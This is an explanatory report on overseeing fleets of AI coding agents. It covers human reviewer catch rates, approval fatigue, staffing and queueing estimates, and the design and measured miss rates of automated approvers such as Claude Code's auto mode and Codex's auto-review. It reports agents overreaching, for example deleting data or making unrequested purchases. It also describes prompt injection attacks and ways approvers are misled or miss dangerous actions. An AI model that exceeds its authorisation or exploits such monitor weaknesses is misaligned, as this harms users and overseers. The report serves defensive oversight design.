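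These rules will apply to high-risk systems in two stages. From 2 December 2027, they will apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include recruitment and workforce management, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

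The European Union set these dates in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponing the original ones by 16 and 12 months. The amendment did not change Article 14's wording but narrowed how it applies to products. Machinery will have matching requirements under its own safety law, and the Commission can limit Article 14 for other products if existing law protects people at least as well. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

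The Act has no separate category for agents (European Commission, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*), so Article 14 covers an agent only if it counts as high-risk. It normally wouldn't cover the example company's coding agents, but it would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, and probably other agents that supply that agent with information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), reports that the Commission intends to treat such combinations as one system.

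According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a company can't avoid that classification by adding an approval step. Under the guidelines, a company may also take on a provider's obligations if it gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. The example company could do this by having its coding agents assess job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

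The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who understands a request but can't refuse it would not meet that standard.

### What the cyber security agencies recommend

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners isn't law, but it is more specific about approvals. The agencies say that agents should not take high-impact actions unless a person has approved them first. They want checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when an agent resets a system, sends network traffic out or deletes critical records. Reviewing every outbound connection would take up nearly all of the reviewers' time, so it makes more sense to require approval only for destinations outside the allowlist.

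The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By this standard, some of the actions in the table that need a person's approval, such as deleting customers' data, shouldn't be part of an agent's job at all. The agencies still want human control, to stop an agent with a low-risk task from moving on to riskier actions unattended. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks in August after an incident, and again recommended having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

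The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well for those with high stakes. This would leave people with fewer requests to review, but the agents' agreement may be weak evidence that an action is safe. Agents built on similar models may share a flaw, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents also tend to reinforce each other's errors. A company that uses such votes should at least have different models vote without seeing each other's answers. It should also consider hiding the result from the human reviewer until they have decided, since a person who knows that five agents have approved a request may not check it carefully.

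## How many requests people can review and what they catch

Even if every dangerous action reaches a suitable reviewer, the reviewer may approve it. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, most reviewers approved a command they should have refused.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

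143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Claude Code's automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The approver blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Neither blocked the remaining 110.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, which would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

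The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they are asked to approve more actions. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly is more likely to reach 50, which could explain part of the drop.

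With so many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. The project was artificial, and a developer whose customers depend on a database would probably look harder at a command that deletes it. Some testers may have been more careful because they knew about the evaluation, but others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product against the manual approval it replaces. The study is good evidence that people giving routine approval can miss most obvious dangers, but another company's reviewers could do much better or worse than 13.6%.

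Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in their own work. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so users' settings are more revealing than their approval rate. By June 2026, about half of users had a standing rule for shell commands, often a very broad one, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

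*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains something harmful.

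### Fatigue and automation bias

Unlike approval fatigue, which comes from the number of requests, automation bias comes from trust in the machine, so it can affect someone who reviews only a few requests a day. The bias is much older than AI agents. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2012 systematic review which found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong.

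Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

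Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. Their rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The rules affected which prompts people saw, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results give no sign that people used the time they saved to look more closely at the remaining prompts.

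### What careful reviewers miss

People also miss errors when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

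In 65 of the other 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own, but often not the kind that would expose the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would show a balance above zero when it should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

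In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would therefore learn very little from a box that asks reviewers to confirm that they have checked a change. The time participants spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

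Interviews suggest professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its code afterwards, many took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some read every line, but they had to start again whenever the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts too. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were much less capable, and reviewers now face longer and more complex work.

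Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its supervisor becomes complacent. In a biology laboratory they studied, researchers asked an agent to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they looked at the agent's method.

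Reviewers also have more to read when several agents work together. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read the messages.

### What a better request can change

A reviewer cannot always tell from an ordinary approval request that an action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are permitted and the file's name is not suspicious, so a reviewer would need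 to see the earlier steps to know that the request breaks the user's rule.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
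| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging that information better may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the 95% interval for the effect of arrangement ran from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers with the fuller displays also reported a much higher workload and refused slightly more harmless requests.

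A display can also make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. So a company can't tell from reviewers' speed or opinions alone whether a display improves their decisions.

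The most useful evidence is often specific to the job. One of the biologists in Passi and Singh's study checked an analysis of walking flies with a simple graph of two legs. The legs should alternate, so if the lines rose and fell together, he knew at once that something was wrong. For a database deletion, the example company could similarly show how many customers it affects and the date of the last backup.

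### How many reviewers 200 agents need

The company's 200 agents take 12,000 actions an hour. If 2% of these need a person's approval after the company sorts them by risk, reviewers receive 240 requests an hour. At two minutes per decision, each hour's requests take 8 hours to review.

Eight reviewers could keep up only if requests arrived at even intervals and nobody took a break. If the company wants its reviewers to be busy at most 70% of the time, it needs 12 people on duty at once (8 ÷ 0.7 = 11.4, rounded up). Covering a full day in three shifts would take 36 people. On the same assumptions, reviewing all 864 requests an hour that cross the sandbox boundary would require 42 people on duty, and reviewing every action would require 572.

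The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the figure of two minutes per decision. At 16 seconds per decision, the median for the short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' study, two reviewers would be enough, but people working at that speed approved more than half of the harmful requests. At 10.8 minutes per decision, the company would need 62 reviewers. The 10.8-minute figure comes from whole programming tasks, so it is probably too high for most approvals, though not for a large code change.

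A company can't tell from its agents' accuracy alone how much of their work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Requests arrive irregularly, so a queue can form even when the reviewers have enough time on average. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent systems, estimates the average wait with a standard formula:

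$$W = \frac{P}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of requests an hour, $c$ is the number of reviewers, and $\mu$ is the number of requests each reviewer can handle in an hour. $P$ is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a request arrives. The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity, and as it approaches zero the wait grows rapidly. For 12 reviewers who take an average of two minutes per decision, the formula gives these waits:

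| Requests an hour | Time reviewers are busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 67% | 4 seconds |
| 300 | 83% | 27 seconds |
| 330 | 92% | 1 minute 23 seconds |
| 345 | 96% | 3 minutes 21 seconds |
| 354 | 98% | 9 minutes 20 seconds |
| 360 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Between 300 and 354 requests an hour, the workload rises by 18% and the average wait becomes about 20 times as long.

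The table's figures apply when any reviewer can take any request. If the company divides the same 12 people into four specialist teams of three, each with a quarter of the 240 requests, the average wait rises from 4 seconds to 53. If one member of a team is away, the other two are fully occupied and their queue keeps growing. Matching requests to experts is still worthwhile, but it requires either more staff than the simple calculation gives or experts who can cover for each other.

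Waits also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI-generated work as a single reviewer, and shows that a few very slow cases can lengthen the queue even if the average review time stays the same. For example, if nine requests in ten take one minute and the tenth takes eleven, the average review time is still two minutes, but the average wait in this model would be about 60% longer than under the assumptions *SARC* uses.

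The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents that share services often run into the same problem at the same time. If the package server failed and all 200 agents asked for another source at once, the reviewers would need an hour and 40 minutes to clear the extra requests, because their normal work leaves room for only 120 more an hour. Grouping identical requests into a single decision for one reviewer would help.

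### How many dangerous actions would get through

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the agents work around the clock. The fleet would then take 1.2 dangerous actions an hour. If all of them reached a reviewer and reviewers caught 13.6%, about 25 a day would get through. If reviewers caught 76%, as the best-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' study did, about seven a day would.

The higher figure is probably optimistic for this company. Half of the requests in that study were harmful, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's, so participants in both were often reminded of what they were looking for. At the example company, only one request in 200 would be dangerous, so a reviewer handling 20 an hour would see one about every ten hours, after about 200 requests that were right to approve. Reviewers would also reach 50 requests after two and a half hours, and by that point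 Anthropic's testers were catching about 5%.

The rate of one in 10,000 is made up, and a company won't know its own rate in advance. But it can estimate the other number in the calculation, the share that its reviewers catch.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure what reviewers catch by adding known dangerous requests to the normal queue and counting how many they refuse. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of past near misses. As in Anthropic's study, approving a planted request must have no effect, so the harness should recognise these requests and never run them.

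Suppose the company plants 50 dangerous requests and its reviewers catch 7. The catch rate is 14%, but with so few tests the 95% interval is roughly 7% to 26%. The company can conclude that its reviewers miss most of these requests, but not that they are better or worse than Anthropic's testers. If its reviewers caught 28 of 200, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 10–19%.

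With one planted request for every 100 real ones, the company would have 50 results after about 21 hours. Collecting 50 results for a single reviewer would take about 250 hours of work, so the test is much better suited to judging the review process than to ranking individuals.

The planted requests should resemble what the agents might really do. If they are all as obvious as a command to delete the customer database, a good result doesn't show whether reviewers would catch subtler dangers, such as a file that contains more data than its name suggests. It makes sense to report results separately for each kind of danger and for early and late in a shift. The company should also measure the false-block rate, the share of harmless requests that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. Reid and colleagues suggest having someone review a sample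 of real requests again with plenty of time and comparing the results with the decisions made under normal pressure.

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are used to measure. At one in 100, they would be twice as common as the real dangers in this example, so they may make reviewers more alert. The company benefits from this as long as it keeps the tests going. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The finding is tentative because the second group had only six people, but it suggests that a yearly exercise would do little to keep reviewers alert from day to day.

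Showing reviewers their results may also help. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice could account for some of the increase.

### Setting load limits

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load over a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. The example company might start with the limits below and adjust them as it learns how its reviewers perform.

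| Measure | Example limit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per reviewer | More than 21 an hour | Reviewers are busy over 70% of the time |
| Age of the oldest request | More than 10 minutes | The queue is growing, or nobody is qualified to answer |
| Median time per decision | Less than 30 seconds | Reviewers are approving without reading |
| Planted errors caught | Fewer than half of the last 50 | Reviewers are overloaded, or requests lack the necessary information |

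The company has to read these measures together, because reviewers can shorten a queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response. When many tasks are waiting, each minute spent on one delays all the others, so reviewers let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Some of the mistakes they miss need repairs later, which add to the queue. A short queue is therefore a bad sign if the time per decision has fallen sharply.

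Time per decision is also easy to misread. A reviewer may open a request and then leave their desk, and if managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait it out without reading anything. A fall in the median time for the same kind of request is more informative than the time spent on any single decision.

### Slowing the agents down

When the load exceeds the limit, the company can add reviewers, delay requests or pause low-priority agents. Pausing agents is usually easier than finding reviewers. Two reviewers on duty at night can make 60 decisions an hour, or 42 if they are kept at most 70% busy. At the usual rate of requests, 42 decisions an hour is enough for 35 agents, so the other 165 should stop or do only work that needs no approval.

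The company can also limit each agent, together with any subagents it starts, to one unanswered request at a time. The queue could then never exceed 200 requests, which 12 reviewers could answer in about 33 minutes. Without this limit, an agent that moves on to other work while it waits can keep adding to a queue that is already too long.

Some requests will still go unanswered. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer responds in time, and gives the example of a purchase order of €50,000 or more that is refused after ten minutes. Allowing unanswered actions would remove the approval step when reviewers were busiest. But a refusal can create work, since an agent may retry or look for another way to do the same thing. The harness should tell the agent that nobody has reviewed the request and pause that part of the task until someone can review it.

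Software can apply these limits automatically, but reviewers also need the authority to pause a group of agents themselves. A reviewer may see the same strange request from five agents, a pattern that none of the measures in the table would show. Refusing the five requests one at a time would leave the other 195 agents running.

Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some of the agents' work for people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge it. At the example company, the engineer who approves deployments might do one deployment a week by hand. This takes time away from reviewing, so the company should account for that time when working out how many reviewers it needs.

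## Letting software approve actions in a person's place

Since people miss so many dangerous requests, a company may prefer to let software decide. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acts as the approver. Anthropic made this mode the default for some plans in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in it. Sessions that run without a user still start in manual mode, so a company with a fleet of unattended agents has to choose auto mode for them.

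### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes a sequence in which most actions never reach the approver.

1. Fixed rules let safe actions pass. The agent can read files, search them, and edit those inside the project, where version control lets the user inspect and undo changes. The user's own narrow rules also apply, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
2. A fast check covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The model answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
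3. If the fast check blocks an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness returns approval to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

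More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, switching off logging, or skipping review of changes to shared systems. By default, the approver trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but a company can add its own servers and services.

The approver also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. It should treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a user who asks "Can we fix this?" hasn't given the agent permission to start changing things.

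### Why the approver doesn't see the agent's explanations

The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The harness removes everything the agent wrote about those actions. Otherwise, an agent that has talked itself into a bad decision could also persuade the approver, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier.

The harness also removes the agent's tool results, so the approver never reads web pages or files that may contain injected instructions. A separate program scans these results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction.

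In Anthropic's tests, the approver did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it could also see the agent's messages and the tool results. When it could see neither these nor the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the approver can't trace a detail to its source. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the approver can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Anthropic has since given the approver some facts that the harness gathers itself rather than taking from the agent, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

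### What Anthropic's tests found

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

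The slower check runs only on actions the fast check blocked, so it can reverse a block but can't catch a dangerous action the fast check missed. It reverses nearly all the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check had blocked.

With only 52 actions, the true miss rate for similar cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to having the project's history overwritten.

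Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since spent two weeks testing the approver with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had worked from. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

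### The comparison of flagged sessions

These tests measure the approver's decisions on chosen examples. To study real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, and not explicitly requested by the user, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

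The comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, the manual sessions will include more work in which an agent could do serious damage. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer between interruptions, which gives the agent more opportunities to cause harm.

The result is also uncertain because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and flagged sessions are probably much more harmful than average. If the safety systems flag milder problems more readily in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ even if the agents behave equally well. The result is encouraging evidence from real work, but it doesn't show that a company that changed modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

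### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that approves or refuses requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions included 720 such requests, and the reviewing agent approved all but seven. After those seven refusals, the working agents found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

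At the same rate, fewer than four of the example company's 864 hourly requests would reach a person. But the approver still does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to start by adding narrow exceptions to the sandbox boundary.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver receives | User's messages and agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible messages and its tools' results |
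| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The error rates don't show which approver is better, since each company used its own examples. OpenAI's 0.9% could include some correct refusals, because OpenAI treats the users' approvals as right.

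The two companies made opposite choices about what the approver should read. OpenAI's approver can see where a detail came from and look up missing facts, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written. Neither company's approver reads the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models are better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. They also found cases where testers misled the approver, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees.

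### What outside tests found

Auto mode has done worse in outside tests than in Anthropic's own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. For example, a user might ask for a clean-up without specifying which of several similar items to remove. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

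More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Even among the 160 actions that the approver did check, it blocked only 29.7% of the dangerous ones, compared with 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks its decisions gave almost no information about which actions were dangerous.

This is consistent with Anthropic's 17%. The tasks concentrate on judging whether the user's words cover a particular action, which Anthropic had already identified as the approver's weak point. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the approver. A company can reduce the problem by having engineers name the exact branch, server or files in each task, and by keeping important configuration files outside the project.

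*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later tested security tools on clearer tasks, using 97 routine ones such as updating a rent payment. It offered each tool thousands of actions that the task didn't need and weighted each action by the harm it could do, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. By this weighting, Auto mode allowed about 30% of the unneeded actions, while the four other tools allowed between 8% and 13%.

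Auto mode interfered less with legitimate work than most of the other tools. It refused 1.3–2.5% of the actions that the tasks permitted and reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points. One of the stricter tools reduced that share by 35 points or more. Another, Progent, writes a list of permitted actions for each task and narrows it as the agent works. With the stronger of two models, it left about 10% open without reducing the share of tasks completed.

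Anthropic built auto mode to stop harmful actions. Sharma and colleagues hold it to a stricter standard, because they also expect it to stop unnecessary actions, many of which are harmless. However, auto mode's result barely improved when they gave even more weight to the most harmful actions. A company should therefore keep narrowing each agent's permissions and not rely on the approver to notice every unnecessary action.

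Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no approver, so the result reflects the models more than the approver. With an OpenAI model in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under full access and 5.83% under auto-review. The sandbox and approver together therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

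### The error rates applied to 200 agents

At 12,000 actions an hour, a false-block rate of 0.4% means about 48 wrong blocks an hour. After each one, the agent usually has to retry once. A single agent is wrongly blocked roughly once every four hours. If its session never ended, it would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about three and a half days from wrong blocks alone.

If 1.2 actions an hour are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the approver would miss between 0.13 and 0.20 of them, depending on which test's miss rate applies. It missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers and 17% in the March test.

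| Who or what checks the actions | Dangerous actions missed | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Testers giving routine approval | 86% | 25 |
| Reviewers shown an action's overall effect | 24% | 7 |
| Auto mode, on the same commands as the testers | 11% | 3 |
| Auto mode, on real overreaching actions | 17% | 5 |
| Auto mode, on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 23 |

All five rows are calculated as if every dangerous action resembled those in the test. The fleet's real total would depend on how many of its dangerous actions come from vague instructions.

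If the company asked people to check whatever the approver blocks, these reviewers would get about 49 requests an hour, only one of them dangerous. That is far fewer than the 240 an hour in the earlier example, but reviewers who see so many false alarms may start overriding blocks by habit. It makes more sense to let agents look for a safer route first and to involve a person only if they can't find one.

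The company could instead use the fast check alone, which would catch about three more dangerous actions a day. But wrong blocks would rise from 48 to 1,020 an hour, which is nearly 7,800 more for each extra dangerous action caught. That could be worthwhile for a few kinds of action, such as changes to customer data, but not for everything the fleet does.

### When one approver guards every agent

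An approver that makes a mistake about one agent's action will probably make the same mistake about another's. Suppose a company with 200 agents moves its package server to a new address and forgets to add that address to the approver's list of trusted services. All 200 agents try to download something, the approver blocks each of them three times, and within minutes 200 sessions need a person.

Approving a dangerous action is a more serious mistake. Suppose a badly written maintenance guide leads all 200 agents to attempt the same dangerous deletion. If each agent had its own approver, and the approvers' errors were independent, an 11% miss rate would let about 22 deletions through. If a single approver reviewed all 200 and always gave the same answer, there would be an 11% chance that every deletion got through and an 89% chance that none did.

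The average is 22 deletions in both cases, so which arrangement is safer depends on the kind of harm. If one success does all the damage, as when an agent publishes a password, a consistent approver is better, because separate approvers would almost certainly let at least one attempt through. If the damage grows with each success, a consistent approver creates a risk of losing everything at once. Auto mode is close to the consistent case. Sharma and colleagues found that it gave the same answer about 95% of the time when they repeated a question.

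The limit of three blocks in a row also applies to each session separately. If 200 agents each attempted the same dangerous action once and then gave up, no session would reach the limit. The company should count similar blocks across the whole fleet and alert a person when they accumulate.

A second approver helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If each misses a share $p$ of dangerous actions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

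$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each approver misses 11% of the actions it should block ($p = 0.11$) and their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), both miss about 1.2%. If their errors coincide completely ($\rho = 1$), both miss 11%, so the second approver adds expense without catching anything more.

The correlation between real models lies between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' answers. At that level, two approvers would together miss about 3.3%, nearly three times as much as two independent ones. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Correlations were higher among the most accurate models, even those from different companies.

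People and software can share blind spots too. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 commands the software missed. If their errors had been independent of the software's, they would have been expected to catch about 16.

### False consensus

Several agents can agree on the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as evidence that it is right. Reid and colleagues call this false consensus and describe two ways it happens. Models with similar training may make the same mistake independently. Agents that see each other's answers may also move towards the majority, because developers train models to be agreeable. Each agent that switches its answer makes the majority look stronger to the rest.

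*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of shared mistakes. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42% for 349 models, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

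The 60% figure doesn't translate directly into a miss rate for approvers. An approver can only allow or block an action, so two approvers that are both wrong about a dangerous action always agree, since both allowed it. The correlation is more relevant here because it measures how often they are wrong about the same action. The models Kim and colleagues tested are now old, but newer research finds the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

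In that study, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best judge outperformed the panel, because the weaker judges made the same mistakes as each other and outvoted it. A company with one clearly better approver may therefore gain more by relying on it than by adding weaker ones.

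*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two leading models checked its 40 test scenarios and certified every one as sound. A simple count then revealed a bias that both had missed. In 25 of the 28 scenarios where the comparison was possible, the larger or later value was the one that didn't belong. After fixing the scenarios, the researchers had to withdraw three of their main findings. A few lines of ordinary statistics were more reliable than the two models' agreement, which had seemed like good evidence.

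### Combining different kinds of checks

Using approval models from different companies may reduce shared errors, but giving the models different evidence is likely to help more. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of a payment. If several approvers read the same misleading note, they may all be fooled. Instead, one could check the invoice, another the company's own record of the supplier, and a third the supplier's website. Few published designs give approvers different evidence in this way.

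For a database deletion, the example company could have a model judge whether the engineer asked for it, and an ordinary program check that a recent backup exists. The program checks only for the backup, so it can't misread the engineer's request, and a persuasive message can't change its result.

Fixed rules and a model can also complement each other. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a model gave a second opinion on every action that a set of rules didn't already block. The miss rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the false-block rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, which would mean 1,080 false blocks an hour in the example fleet. Asking the model only about actions that the rules had marked as doubtful kept about 80% of the improvement in the miss rate, with about 30% of the added false blocks.

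### Whether software should replace the reviewer

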